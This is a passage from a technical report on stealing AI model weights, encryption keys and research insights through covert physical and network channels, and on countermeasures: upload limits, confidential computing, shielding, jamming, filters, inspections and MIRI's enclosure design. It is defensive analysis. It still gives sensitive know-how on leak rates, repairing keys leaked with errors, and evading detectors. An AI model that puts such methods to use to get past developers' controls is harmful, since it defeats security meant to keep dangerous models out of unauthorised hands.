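Brown and colleagues assume the defender has a fixed chance p of discovering the attack on any given day. An attack lasting T days then succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. They set p at 0.1% but call the value "highly situational". The table applies their formula to sending out a terabyte and adds a higher p to represent a more watchful defender.

| Data rate | Days needed | Success if p is 0.1% | Success if p is 1% |
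|---|---|---|---|
| 8.1 Mbit/s | 11.4 | 99% | 89% |
| 2 Mbit/s | 46 | 95% | 63% |
| 300 kbit/s | 309 | 73% | 4.5% |
| 21.6 kbit/s | about 4,290 | 1.4% | Practically zero |

If the defender has a 0.1% chance of finding the attacker each day, detection takes 1,000 days on average. The Soviet bugs in the embassy typewriters lasted eight years, and an operation that long would need only about 32 kbit/s to send a terabyte. Those bugs are not typical, since they are famous partly for lasting so long. A slow, regular signal also gives the defender the same thing to look for every day, which Brown and colleagues ignore by assuming a constant daily chance of detection, p.

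If malware takes many months to read the weights piece by piece, the model could change in the meantime. Brown and colleagues tested a defence in which the server regularly transforms the weights, without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days no longer fit together. They found that an attacker can reverse part of the transformation with standard mathematics. They recovered a single layer with little extra training, but reconstructing a whole model was much harder. An attacker with enough storage can avoid the problem by copying the file once and sending the copy, which would take up only 131 GB at 1 bit per parameter.

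A newer model could still come out before the transfer finished. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, about three months after Claude Sonnet 3.7. If Sonnet 3.7's weights came to a terabyte, a thief who started sending them at 300 kbit/s on launch day would have had less than a third of them when Opus 4 came out. At 21.6 kbit/s, sending a terabyte would take nearly 12 years. A transfer that finished in late 2026 would have started in early 2015, two years before Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

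How much that matters depends on why the attacker wants the model. A competitor gains little from weights that are no better than those of freely available models, and a trillion-parameter model is now free to download. Age matters less to an attacker who wants to misuse the model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) treats stolen weights as dangerous because the thief could run the model without the company's safeguards and monitoring. A model that can help somebody build a weapon can still do so a year later, so it is worth stealing until an equally capable model is freely available or defenders can counter the threat. Such an attacker may accept a transfer that takes 309 days, but probably not one that takes 12 years.

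### Upload limits

The same argument applies to theft of weights over the network, and developers have started to act on it there. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 post by Ryan Greenblatt, proposes capping the total data that leaves the servers holding the weights. If the model's legitimate output over its lifetime is smaller than its weights, the cap can be set below the size of the weights, and a thief cannot get them out even after taking over every server.

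Greenblatt expected a developer's best model to generate about as many tokens as it has parameters. Under a common rule, a model is trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. He reasoned that if a model processed vastly more tokens than that for customers, the developer would do better to spend more on training a stronger one. Most of the tokens processed for customers are prompts, which the model receives as input. A token takes up about 17 bits and a parameter 8 or 16, so the model's output and its weights would be similar amounts of data.

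The output of a popular service can exceed the size of its model's weights many times over. In February 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company generated about 100 billion words a day, or roughly 130 billion tokens. At that rate, the number of tokens generated would match the 1.8 trillion parameters that Brown and colleagues assume for GPT-4 in two weeks. However, several models shared that traffic, and Greenblatt warned that the scheme suits heavily used, weaker models less well.

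Greenblatt also proposed compressing the output. The developer puts a copy of a weaker model, one whose theft it could tolerate, on both sides of the boundary. The weaker model predicts each token, and the inner servers send only the information needed to correct the prediction, so a token that is easy to guess takes almost no data to send. He thought 0.1 bits per token might be achievable in an optimistic case. For 130 billion tokens a day, that would cut the daily total from about 276 GB to 1.6 GB, and a thief who took over the entire link would need about 20 months to send a terabyte, compared with under four days without compression.

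Both sides can compress, and the result depends on who compresses more. If the defender shrinks the output a hundredfold and the attacker shrinks the weights eightfold, the defender has a net gain of about twelvefold.

The attacker also cannot use the whole link without being noticed. In Brown and colleagues' scenario, an attacker who controls 200,000 user accounts hides the weights in normal replies, using at most a tenth of each reply. If the users receive only text, this comes to 56 kbit/s. At that rate, a 3.6 TB file would take over 16 years to send uncompressed, or 188 days compressed 32×. If each user also receives one image a day, the rate rises to 2.8 Mbit/s, and the times fall to 118 days uncompressed and under four days compressed. A well-hidden theft over the network can therefore be about as slow as one over the faster radio channels.

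Anthropic introduced early limits of this kind in its 2025 security standard. It aims to set them low enough that it would detect a theft before it finished, even if the attacker had already broken deep into its systems. The company presents the limits as a step towards keeping weights on air-gapped networks, if that becomes necessary. According to the summary of Edher's talk, however, a true air gap is impractical for researchers who work remotely, and legitimate traffic runs at megabytes per second. At one megabyte per second, an attacker would need 11.6 days to send out a terabyte. Defenders therefore have to rely heavily on alerts about unusual traffic. Anthropic's 2025 standard did not cover attackers working for states that target the company specifically, who are the most likely users of covert physical channels.

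Greenblatt gave about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply guarantee that nobody steals the weights without breaking into the building, and about a 60% chance that they would be a useful extra defence even without a guarantee. His design also includes a Faraday cage and a single entrance. Physical channels matter more as the upload limit gets tighter. A 300 kbit/s radio signal would add almost nothing to a link that carries gigabits per second, but it would more than double the leak from an enclave limited to 254 kbit/s.

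## Encryption keys and other small secrets

*ODINI*'s magnetic signal reached a sensor a metre from a server at 1 bit/s. At that rate, a 256-bit encryption key takes 4 minutes and 16 seconds to send, while a one-terabyte file would take 254,000 years. At 0.2 bit/s, the rate a phone received 10 cm from a desktop computer, the key takes about 21 minutes. SPECTER's USB channel, at 0.2 to 1 bit/s, would take about 4 to 21 minutes. Even BitWhisper's heat channel, at its top speed of 8 bits per hour, would send the key in 32 hours. Low bandwidth therefore gives a key almost no protection, and the 1 bit/s that the Orange Book accepted in most settings is fast enough to steal one.

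One wrong bit in a key turns the decrypted file into nonsense. If a channel flips 1% of its bits at random, a 256-bit key arrives intact only about 8% of the time. But a key is short enough to send repeatedly. At 1 bit/s, three copies take less than 13 minutes, and a majority vote on each bit recovers the key 93% of the time. If the channel flips 10% of its bits, nine copies take 38 minutes, and a majority vote leaves about 0.2 wrong bits on average.

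The thief can also repair a nearly correct key by trial and error if they have something to test it on, such as the encrypted file. There are about 2.8 million ways to choose three wrong bits out of 256, and an ordinary computer can try them all in about a second. Since the malware gets no reply, it can repeat the key all night, sending 112 copies in eight hours at 1 bit/s.

### Stealing cryptocurrency keys

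*BeatCoin* (Guri, 2018) examines the theft of bitcoin private keys. A bitcoin owner authorises payments with a 256-bit private key, and because the ownership record is public, anyone who has the key can spend the money from any computer. Owners of large sums often keep the key in a "cold wallet", a computer that never goes online. Some wallets generate all their keys from one 128-bit seed. Sending that seed at 1 bit/s would take about two minutes and expose every key.

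Guri demonstrated the theft on the wallet of a fictional owner named Satoshi, and reported that the key got out in a few seconds by radio and by sound. He also estimated how long a 256-bit key would take over other published channels:

| Channel | Receiver | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| USB drive or other removable media | Computer | Under 0.01 seconds |
| Radio from a video cable (AirHopper) | Phone | Under 1 second |
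| Ultrasound from loudspeakers | Computer or phone | 1–20 seconds |
| Power lines (PowerHammer) | Dedicated receiver | 30–300 seconds |
| Hard-drive noise | Computer or phone | 100–200 seconds |
| Radio from memory (GSMem) | Phone | About 300 seconds |
| Magnetic fields | Phone | 70–1,000 seconds |
| Fan noise | Computer or phone | 1,000–2,000 seconds |

The shortest times are optimistic. AirHopper finishes within a second only at its top speed of 480 bit/s, and at its lower speed of 100 bit/s it would take 2.6 seconds. The 30 seconds for power lines assumes 10 bit/s at the building's electrical panel, where about 4% of the bits were wrong. That leaves around 11 errors in a key, too many to find easily by searching, so the malware would have to send the key about three times. The conclusion still holds, since a thief can easily wait a few minutes longer.

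The table also shows why a thief would try the USB drive first. To make a payment, the owner prepares a transaction on an online computer, carries it to the cold wallet on a drive, signs it there and carries it back. Malware can hide the key on the drive for the return trip. Some wallets avoid this by displaying the signed transaction as a QR code, which the owner scans with a phone. Guri points out that malware could hide the key in that code, or in a second image too faint for the owner to see, so that a compromised phone picks up the key with the transaction.

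### When a leaked key exposes model weights

A key that decrypts a model's weights is useless to a thief who doesn't also get the encrypted weights by some other route. The malware has to be able to read the key, and the key has to be the one that decrypts the thief's copy.

In its study of how attackers might steal weights, RAND (2024) warns that an attacker could use a side channel to steal a key that decrypts the weights or gives access to a system holding them. Many consider side channels too slow to leak a full set of weights, which is much larger than a key. RAND cites an experiment in which Genkin and colleagues extracted decryption keys from a computer's electrical emanations from outside the room, using equipment that cost $3,000.

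That experiment needed no malware. The eavesdropper works out the key from faint traces it leaves in the signal while the computer is using it. Malware that can read the key transmits the bits directly, which is much easier for the receiver, but somebody has to get the malware onto the machine first. The experts RAND consulted disagreed widely about how feasible side-channel attacks are.

The encrypted copy might come from a backup. RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies" among the ways around a good security system, such as backups, leftover files from training and researchers' temporary copies. Attackers once took user data from backups that Uber kept in a less secure environment. Encryption may make staff less careful, because a backup that nobody can read seems harmless to send by courier or leave with a storage company.

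A thief could copy a one-terabyte encrypted backup of the weights from a storage site and move it by network or in a van. Malware on an air-gapped server would wait until the server loads the weights, find the key in its memory and send it out by magnetic field or through the power cable. The thief could then decrypt the whole backup, although the covert channel carried only the 256-bit key.

An attacker who controls the software that creates the backup needs no covert channel, because the software can encrypt the backup with a key the attacker already knows. A stolen login key or password is useful only to someone who can reach the system that accepts it. On an isolated network, that means someone already inside, but the stolen login could be very useful if the developer also keeps the weights on a system with an outside connection.

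### Keeping keys out of reach

A hardware security module (HSM) is a separate, tamper-resistant device that stores keys and uses them internally, so they never enter the computer's ordinary memory. The hardware wallets that some bitcoin owners use work the same way. They sign payments inside the device, so malware on the attached computer can't read the key, although researchers have found flaws in such hardware.

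An HSM is too slow to decrypt a terabyte every time a server starts, so companies usually encrypt each file with its own data key and use a master key inside the HSM to encrypt the data keys. The master key stays in the HSM, but an HSM alone doesn't stop the attack because the data key has to go to the server, where malware may be able to read it from memory.

A simple remedy is to encrypt each copy of the weights with a different data key. A key leaked from a server's memory then decrypts only the copy on that server, not a stolen backup. This works only if the HSM does not let servers that run the model decrypt the backup's data key. Otherwise, the malware can request that key and send it out instead.

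Confidential computing also protects the key on the server. The processor or AI accelerator decrypts the weights in a protected area that the operating system can't read. A key service releases the data key only after the chip proves which software it is running. RAND includes this in its benchmark for Security Level 4, and its experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step. In mid-2024, however, RAND considered the technology not yet ready for production. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues likewise keeps keys in a part of the accelerator that the host computer can't read.

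Confidential computing doesn't help if the malware is part of the approved software, for example in a library that the model's own program uses. The hardware can also have flaws. RAND cites one that let a process read data another program had left in a graphics chip's memory, and another that let researchers extract secret keys from Apple's processors. An attacker who gets hold of a hardware security module can try to open it, using methods that RAND says include drilling, acid, freezing and feeding the chip an abnormal clock signal. These attacks take skill and physical access, and anyone with that access could probably also plant a transmitter.

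According to RAND, some people in operations or legal departments have emergency access to every relevant encryption key. An attacker would then do better to infect one of their computers than the server. RAND's benchmark for SL5 removes this target by ruling out any system for recovering keys, but a developer that loses its key loses access to the encrypted copy.

Changing keys regularly (key rotation) offers little protection against most of these channels. At 1 bit/s, a key would have to change more often than every four minutes to expire before the malware finished sending it. A daily change would defeat BitWhisper, which sends at most 192 bits in a day, but almost no faster channel.

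Rotation also doesn't protect a file that the thief already has. If the thief copied the backup in March and malware leaked March's key before it was replaced, changing the key in April makes no difference. Rotation helps if the key changes between the two thefts, because the thief then has an old file and a new key. For this to work, the developer has to re-encrypt the weights with a new data key. Many systems change only the master key and use it to re-encrypt the same data keys, so a stolen data key still works.

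Rotation works better for login keys, because an expired login key no longer grants access. A temporary key that lasts 15 minutes would expire before malware could finish sending it at 0.2 bit/s, but not at 1 bit/s. Malware could also look for the longer-lasting secret that the system uses to issue temporary keys, but an HSM can protect that secret.

### Passwords, settings and research findings

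Many other valuable secrets are small. The sizes in the table below are estimates, and the times assume that a channel runs without errors or interruptions. The fastest column uses the speed at which PowerHammer sent data from a server to a sensor on the server's power cable.

| Secret | Size | At 0.2 bit/s | At 1 bit/s | At 100 bit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12-character password | 96 bits | 8 minutes | 1.6 minutes | 1 second |
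| 256-bit key | 256 bits | 21 minutes | 4.3 minutes | 2.6 seconds |
| Secret part of a 4,096-bit RSA key | 2,048 bits | 2.8 hours | 34 minutes | 20 seconds |
| Training settings, or a description of a model's architecture | 2 kB | 22 hours | 4.4 hours | 2.7 minutes |
| Five pages of research findings | 15 kB | 6.9 days | 33 hours | 20 minutes |
| 100,000 lines of code, compressed | 1 MB | 1.3 years | 93 days | 22 hours |

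RSA is a common method for logins and digital signatures. An RSA key file is a few kilobytes, but the thief needs only one of the two prime numbers the key is built from. Ordinary compression tools shrink English text to about a quarter of its size, so the five pages would take about eight hours at 1 bit/s.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), examines how to protect research findings of this kind. It defines algorithmic insights as new techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival who stole a year's worth of these insights could therefore do the same work with about a third of the computing power.

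Some insights fit in one sentence. The rule behind Greenblatt's estimate of model output, "Train on about 20 tokens of text per parameter", is under 400 bits long, so a 1 bit/s channel could transmit it in about six minutes.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that insights are harder to contain than weights. A developer can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but insights are in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and can leak "through low-bandwidth channels, such as conversations or observable screens". Listening to a conversation or looking at a screen is a much simpler way to steal an idea than the channels in the earlier sections. The experts they consulted rated threats that involve people as highly feasible for every kind of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states.

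Covert physical channels matter only after a developer has closed the easier routes. At the two highest of the report's five levels of protection, researchers work in isolated, compartmented facilities shielded against emanations and accept limits on their travel and communication. These measures restrict daily work much more than guarding a set of servers does.

Malware can also find a key more easily than an important finding, because a key usually has a known format and location, while the finding may be one paragraph among thousands of documents. The malware has to choose what to send without outside instructions, and a wrong choice could waste days. If the machine runs a capable language model, the malware could in principle use it to find and summarise the important documents, which would remove much of this difficulty.

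### Reading a model's architecture through a wall

An eavesdropper can learn some small secrets without any malware. *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2026), presented at the NDSS security conference, describes ModelSpy, which uses radio emissions from a graphics processor (GPU) to work out the architecture of the AI model running on it. The architecture is the list of the model's processing layers, with the type and settings of each. ModelSpy does not recover the model's weights.

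The method relies on the effect that BitJabber uses on purpose, where memory activity changes the strength of a radio signal. Each type of layer uses memory in its own pattern, so the signal rises and falls as the model runs each layer. The receiver was a software-defined radio and an antenna, small enough to hide in a backpack. A recording took 0.12 seconds on average.

A neural network then turned the recording into a list of layers. To train it, Xiao and colleagues ran 2,300 models on their own GPUs and logged the memory activity with an ordinary developer's tool, because these logs were easier to collect and label than radio recordings. They added radio recordings from 260 other models and tested the network on 260 more that it had never seen. The models had between 2 and 152 layers. Some were variants of well-known designs, such as the image classifiers AlexNet, VGG and ResNet and the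 language model BERT, and the team generated others at random.

The tests used five consumer Nvidia graphics cards, the RTX 3060, 3060 Ti, 3070, 4060 and 4060 Ti. The first row of the table is the average over all five, and the other rows are for the 3060 Ti alone.

| Position of the antenna | Layer types correct | Layer settings correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m, average of five GPUs | 97.6% | 94.0% |
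| 1 m, no wall | 97.1% | 88.4% |
| Behind a 25 cm concrete wall | 96.1% | 85.7% |
| 5 m | about 87% | 81.7% |

Xiao and colleagues reported a working distance of up to 6 m. At 7 m, the accuracy for layer types dropped to 42%. In a preliminary test, a larger dish antenna worked from more than 10 m away.

The 97.6% is the share of moments in the recording that the network matched to the right type of layer, so long-running layers count for more than short ones. A stricter measure is how many layers somebody would have to add, remove or change to correct the list. This averaged 14% of the length of the true list, or about one correction for every seven layers, and was 20% for ResNet-101. The reconstructions were still close enough to be useful. When the team trained four of them on the same images as the originals, they came within one percentage point of the originals' accuracy.

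Knowing a model's architecture helps an attacker build a similar model and use it to design inputs that fool the original, such as a road sign that a self-driving car misreads. In the team's tests on small images, knowing the architecture raised the success rate of such attacks by about 20 percentage points over a standard method that combines several common architectures. To copy what the original model can do, the attacker would still need either its weights or training data and computing power.

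ModelSpy's results depend on how well the attacker knows the target's hardware and software. When the network had trained on one generation of GPU and the target used another, it identified layer types with an average accuracy of 70.5%. A Wi-Fi access point a metre from the target reduced layer-type accuracy from 97.1% to 88.4%.

Large language models add further problems. ModelSpy did well on variants of BERT, needing about one correction for every eleven layers, but BERT is tiny by current standards. Xiao and colleagues show recordings of newer models such as Llama in which the repeating steps are visible, but they do not report how accurately ModelSpy reconstructs those models. A frontier model also runs on many GPUs at once, and the team left separating their signals with several antennas to future work. The antenna would have to be within a few metres of the right servers, in a hall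 full of similar emitters.

ModelSpy can identify only the layer types in its training data. Many developers publish their architectures along with their weights, so the standard layers of a language model are hardly secret. A frontier developer probably most wants to hide a new type of layer or an unusual way of combining layers, and the attacker's network would not have been trained on examples of either.

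## Countermeasures and their cost in an AI data center

A covert channel can carry at most C = B log₂(1 + S/N) bits per second, where B is the width of its frequency band, S is the signal power and N is the noise power. Distance, shielding, filters and optical fibre weaken the signal, jamming raises the noise, and removing the parts that could send or receive leaves the channel no band to use. Detection limits how long the channel runs but not its speed. None of the works discussed here tested these defences on a working AI rack, so the effects below are inferred from physics, product specifications and experiments on other equipment.

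### Weakening the signal

**Distance** alone is a poor defense against a fast radio channel. TrojPix's signal was about 15 dB above the noise at 20 m, enough for a capacity of about 100 Mbit/s. In open space, the capacity would still be 7.9 Mbit/s at 200 m and about 91 kbit/s at 2 km. Real receivers do much worse than this limit, and TrojPix recovered its last complete packet at 208 m. Distance helps more against retroreflectors and slow magnetic fields, whose signals fade faster. It does not protect against a receiver carried inside the fence.

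**Shielding** can remove far more. Nearly all the radio signal that escapes a steel box leaves through its openings. As a rule of thumb, the fraction of a wave's strength that passes through a slot is the slot's length divided by half the wavelength. At 800 MHz, the memory clock frequency in the BitJabber tests, half a wavelength is 19 cm, so a 1 cm gap beside a door limits protection to about 25 dB. According to MIRI, tests indicate that some enclosures designed to NSA 94-106, the NSA's specification for shielded rooms, reach 100 dB between 100 MHz and 10 GHz. Slowly changing magnetic fields still pass through them.

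**Low-pass filters** on the power cables let the 50 or 60 Hz supply through and weaken higher frequencies. *Preserving Information Security at Data Centres* (Currie, 2023) gives benchmarks of 100 dB of attenuation from 10 kHz to 10 GHz for a building's mains supply, and 60 dB from 100 kHz to 1 GHz for single pieces of equipment. Currie is a director of MPE, a company that sells such filters. Ordinary commercial filters work only up to about 30 MHz, but emission security has to cover higher frequencies too.

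A filter of the first kind would block the ripple that Shao and colleagues used, because power supplies switch at tens of kilohertz. It would not reliably block signals below 10 kHz, such as the 5 to 7 kHz band that PowerHammer could use from inside a virtual machine, or the once-a-second load changes that Wolf and colleagues detected. A filter at the building's entrance does not stop somebody from listening at a socket inside. The filter also has to sit in the wall of a shield, or the signal can travel past it as a radio wave and couple back onto the cable on the other side.

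**Optical fibre** used in place of copper carries no electric current, so it doesn't radiate like a copper cable, and an implant like the one that read Ethernet traffic has no wire to tap. Racks still contain copper in their power cables and short internal links. Altered hardware could also use the fibre as a covert channel, by sending data at a wavelength that the monitors ignore or by varying the timing or polarization of legitimate light. MIRI proposes converting the light to an electrical signal and back at the boundary, so that no light from inside leaves. Data hidden in packet headers and timing could still pass. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the same MIRI team, points to NetWarden, a reprogrammed network switch from Rice University that erases such patterns.

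### Why AI racks are harder to shield than a room

A shielded room for a group of AI racks needs much more power, ventilation and access than one for a few people and computers.

**Air** needs the largest openings in the shielding. If eight racks draw a megawatt and liquid cooling removes 85% of the heat, fans must remove the other 150 kW. With the air warming by 12 °C, that takes about 10 cubic metres of air per second, or roughly 4 m² of vents at 2.5 metres per second. Cooling the same racks entirely by air would take about 28 m². Engineers can fill the vents with a honeycomb of narrow metal tubes, which blocks radio waves with wavelengths much longer than a tube's width. Each tube-width of depth weakens these waves by very roughly 30 dB. The honeycomb also resists the airflow and collects dust, and its frame has to touch the wall all the way round.

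A tube does not block the signal if a power cable runs through it, because the wire carries the signal along. MIRI counts 64 power cables for a group of eight racks, and each needs its own filter unless one large filter serves them all. Currie's company makes filters for 16 to 4,800 amperes. At 415 volts, the largest could feed about 3.5 MW if its rating applies to each of the three phases, so a 100 MW site would need about 30 at its entrance. The filters take up space, waste some power and let small currents leak to earth.

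**Metal coolant pipes** conduct too, so each one needs a continuous electrical connection to the shield where it passes through. Water makes radio waves about nine times shorter, so a wide pipe full of water can carry frequencies that it would block if empty, although the water also absorbs them.

Fibre fits easily through narrow tubes, but there is a lot of it. Eight of Nvidia's current racks hold 576 accelerators. If each accelerator has one outside link of eight fibres, a common arrangement, about 4,600 fibres would pass through the wall.

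Repairing hardware inside a shielded enclosure requires opening the door, which leaves a gap far wider than 1 cm and wears the seals. Hardware in the largest AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft guide from NIST (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026).

MIRI cites airflow, power cabling and optical links as reasons for not relying on full NSA 94-106 shielding around racks. Its design uses a leakier enclosure and adds noise to make up the difference.

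### Adding noise

MIRI bounds the capacity of a shielded and jammed channel as follows:

C ≤ B log₂(1 + a P_signal / P_jamming)

P_signal is the power of the strongest signal an attacker can send without discovery, a is the fraction of it that gets through the shielding, and P_jamming is the power of the defender's noise. To limit a 1 GHz band to 1 kbit/s, the signal has to be 62 dB weaker than the noise. If malware radiated one microwatt in total, and the noise came from the same place, the jammer would need about 1.6 watts. An implant radiating a tenth of a watt would require 160 kW of noise, which is impractical, but a sensor can easily find a transmitter that strong.

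The formula assumes that the jammer's noise reaches the attacker's receiver at full strength. This fits a receiver hidden in the next rack, behind a metal sheet, with the jammer pointed at the receiver. If the receiver is outside the enclosure, the wall weakens both the signal and the noise, so the effects of the two defences don't add together. The attacker then faces the lower of the wall's limit and the jammer's limit.

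Jamming normally blinds the defender's own sensors too, and MIRI describes two ways around this. The jammer can pause at moments the attacker can't predict, too briefly for a hidden transmitter to react. These pauses must be rare, because outside receivers are also unjammed during them. Alternatively, the defender can supply the jamming signal in advance for the sensor to subtract. Ordinary radios have cancelled 39 dB of their own jamming this way, without special hardware.

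MIRI would use the second method on power cables, where filters leave a band of about 10 kHz open, and expects it to reduce the capacity to tens of bits per second per cable. Limiting a cable to 50 bit/s requires noise about 25 dB above the signal. At that rate, the 64 cables would carry 3.2 kbit/s in total, compared with 640 kbit/s if signal and noise were equally strong.

Slow changes in load are harder to mask with noise. If malware raises and lowers a rack's power by 25 kW once a second, noise 25 dB stronger would have to swing by about 450 kW, which no device clipped to a cable can produce. The band is only about 1 Hz wide, so even a signal 40 dB above the noise would carry just 13 bit/s, but that is enough to send a 256-bit key in 20 seconds.

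Radio jammers are also illegal in the United States and many other countries. MIRI suggests that a jammer inside a metal enclosure may be legal but leaves the question open.

### Removing emitters, receivers and hiding places

A site can unplug speakers, cover status lamps, replace hard drives and keep monitors out of the machine hall. Each measure is cheap and fully closes the channel it targets. None of them can close the channels that use memory and power supplies, which every server needs.

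Banning phones, cameras and microphones removes the most convenient receivers. To make it harder to bring one in, Thiergart and colleagues require interlocking double doors at each entrance to a protected area and at least two authorised people inside, with an escort for everyone else. But a server's management controller, a small computer that administrators use to restart and monitor the server remotely, can also act as a receiver because it records temperature, power draw and fan speed. An attacker who takes over these controllers could use them to pick up one server's heat or power signal from neighbouring servers, without bringing anything into the building. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends, for reasons unrelated to covert channels, giving the management network the highest level of protection, which would also help against this attack.

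Inspectors can look for implants. A simple test of an enclosure is to switch on a jammer inside and measure what leaks out. To find altered parts, inspectors can compare X-ray images with those of a known good part, which Thiergart and colleagues also require. The most thorough method is to take a rack apart. If a fraction p of all racks hides an implant and inspectors check n racks at random, the chance that they find at least one is

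P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This assumes that inspectors never miss an implant in a rack they check. MIRI prices a rack at $4 million and considers a sample of ten, which would cost tens of millions of dollars to disassemble or destroy.

| Share of racks with an implant | Chance of finding one in 10 racks | Racks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 94% | 11 |
| 10% | 65% | 29 |
| 1% | 10% | 299 |

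Destroying 299 racks would cost about $1.2 billion. Teardowns can therefore discourage somebody who needs implants in many racks, but they are unlikely to find an implant in only one rack.

### Detection

In Cankaya's system, sensors around the racks monitor for suspicious levels of radio or sound and send out only an alarm, so that they don't become a leak themselves. They detect only signals that stand out from the background, so an attacker can respond by sending more weakly and slowly.

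A technical alarm doesn't show who caused it. Cankaya warns that an attacker can pass off a real signal as a fault if faults are common, and proposes testing to identify typical false alarms and agreeing in advance on how to investigate them. A reader of Cankaya's paper objected on the forum LessWrong that a cheater could deliberately stay within the range of ordinary false alarms until the operators learned to ignore them. The reader argued that no investigation procedure fixes this, because the false-alarm rate comes from the detector. The objection seems right to me only for weak signals, since a cheater who stays in that range must accept a low data rate.

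Even rare false alarms add up across a large data center. A site with 100,000 accelerators has about 174 groups of eight racks. If each group's sensors gave one false alarm in 1,000 days, the site would have one about every six days. Stopping a group for a day to investigate wastes about $22,000 of hardware time, assuming its racks cost $32 million and last four years. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the cost of lost computing time complicates decisions about containing an attack. That cost also gives operators a reason to dismiss alarms without investigating.

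Cankaya points out that attackers can also practise on a replica of the defences, then use only the methods that reliably get past it. Defenders can test their defences by running a known covert channel on their own servers and trying to receive it outside. Thiergart and colleagues keep NIST's requirement to test for data theft but don't specify how often to test or whether to include physical channels.

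The response time adopted for intruders is five minutes where secret material lies outside approved containers. In that time, BitJabber's fastest setting could send 11 MB to a receiver that an intruder held beside the server. That is enough for hundreds of thousands of keys, but only about a hundred-thousandth of a terabyte.

### MIRI's enclosure for eight racks

MIRI's Technical Governance Team published its design in May 2026 to help governments verify compliance with a possible future agreement limiting what AI chips may do, rather than to stop thieves. Each side would want to check the other, so inspectors would install network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable, at an AI data center. The owner could cheat by sending data past the taps, so the design has to block covert channels that the owner may have created on purpose.

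The few kilobits per second that MIRI tolerates are far too little to train a model across several groups of racks, which requires constantly exchanging huge amounts of data. The boundary encloses eight racks, a standard unit in Nvidia's designs and enough to run a model without fast links to other groups.

| Way out | MIRI's measures |
|---|---|
| Radio | Sheet metal on at least five sides and between racks, with jammers and listening antennas inside |
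| Power cables | Low-pass filters and added noise |
| Optical fibre | Conversion to electricity and back, or taps whose full abilities remain secret |
| Ultrasound in air | The same metal, with ducts that turn at least two right angles |
| Vibration | Air between racks and soft mounts underneath |
| Coolant | Water that falls through open air into a grounded plastic tank |
| Tunnels | A tempered glass plate under each rack, which shatters if somebody drills into it |

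Each right-angle turn in a duct weakens ultrasound by 15 to 25 dB. The turns weaken radio waves less, because metal ducts can guide them round corners, so the vents also need honeycomb panels. Letting the cooling water fall into a clear, open tank breaks the continuous column of water that would carry ultrasound, and the tank would reveal a cable hidden in the pipe. But cooling loops for chips are normally sealed, and an open tank would need an extra pump and more water treatment.

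MIRI estimates that the parts cost $35,000 to $150,000 per group, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks. The 68 m² of sheet steel costs only $310 to $445, although cutting and assembling it costs more. The power filters probably account for most of the total, perhaps along with the jamming and monitoring electronics. The cost of the filters is also the least certain, because manufacturers build them mostly to order and by hand. For the low end of the range, MIRI assumed mass production, added up the cost of a filter's main components, and doubled it to cover assembly and testing.

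For the site with 100,000 accelerators, the parts would cost $6 million to $26 million, compared with about $5.6 billion for the racks. Taps between a data center and the outside world cost even less, under 0.01% of the data center's cost, according to Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*.

MIRI's range leaves out several costs. For a group that trains models together with other groups, converting every optical link would cost a single-digit percentage of the price of the servers. One percent of the price of eight racks is $320,000, more than twice the top of the range. Guards would add to this. As a rough illustration, ten posts staffed around the clock, with about five people per post at $100,000 each, would cost $5 million a year. Taking apart ten racks once could cost more than all the parts for the site.

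The design comes from a three-week study, and nobody has built it. MIRI expects the parties to an agreement to build a prototype and have experts attack it before trusting it. If time were short, MIRI would start with radio and power lines, which an attacker can use without hidden hardware.

The design also relies on an adversary who has a lot to lose if caught. A government that has signed an agreement loses a great deal if inspectors find one implant, so even an imperfect search can deter it. A foreign intelligence service that steals a model has much less to lose, because discovery ends its access but it keeps what it has already received. The walls, filters and noise would work against both, but inspections would do little to deter the intelligence service. However, a company protecting its own model controls the building and chooses the hardware, so a thief would find it much harder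 to plant devices than a cheating owner would.

### Full TEMPEST protection and the draft standards

These works contain no published price for a fully TEMPEST-protected AI data center. According to an undated page from SANS, a security training company, TEMPEST certification is "extremely expensive" for private companies, which led to the cheaper and less secure ZONE standard. Newer requirements have replaced those the page describes, so it is weak evidence of today's prices.

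Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept a retrofit that adds less than 10% to the cost of the hardware, and ideally less than 1%. For eight racks, those limits are roughly $3.2 million and $320,000. Full protection could cost about 20 times MIRI's highest estimate and still stay under the 10% limit. Slower repairs and extra cooling equipment might matter more than the purchase price, as they did with Bell's shielded cipher machine.

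Thiergart and colleagues want builders to include emission protection from the start. IAPS agrees that building security in is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and warns that private companies are likely to spend too little because they don't bear the full cost of a theft. MIRI's low estimate is compatible with this because a limit of a few kilobits per second is a much looser target than full TEMPEST protection, and metal boxes inside an existing hall can't provide a wide controlled zone or soundproof outer walls.

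NIST's draft SP 800-239 (Guo and Tomlinson, July 2026) covers only the computing environment and leaves the building, power, cooling and site perimeter to a related project. It recommends logging, strict checks on every user and device, human approval of critical actions, and confidential computing. It mentions air gaps, and gateways that limit the rate of traffic at some high-security sites, but gives no rate. It discusses side channels only as a risk between customers who share hardware or as a way to steal login details, and it recommends no limits on emissions.

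Those limits may come from elsewhere. At a NIST workshop on 22 and 23 July (NIST, 2026), Luis Cosio, who co-wrote the SL5 draft, presented "AI705". It adapts ICD 705, the US intelligence agencies' rules for building secure rooms, to protect AI data centers against emissions. Another session covered a general framework for AI data center security standards from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

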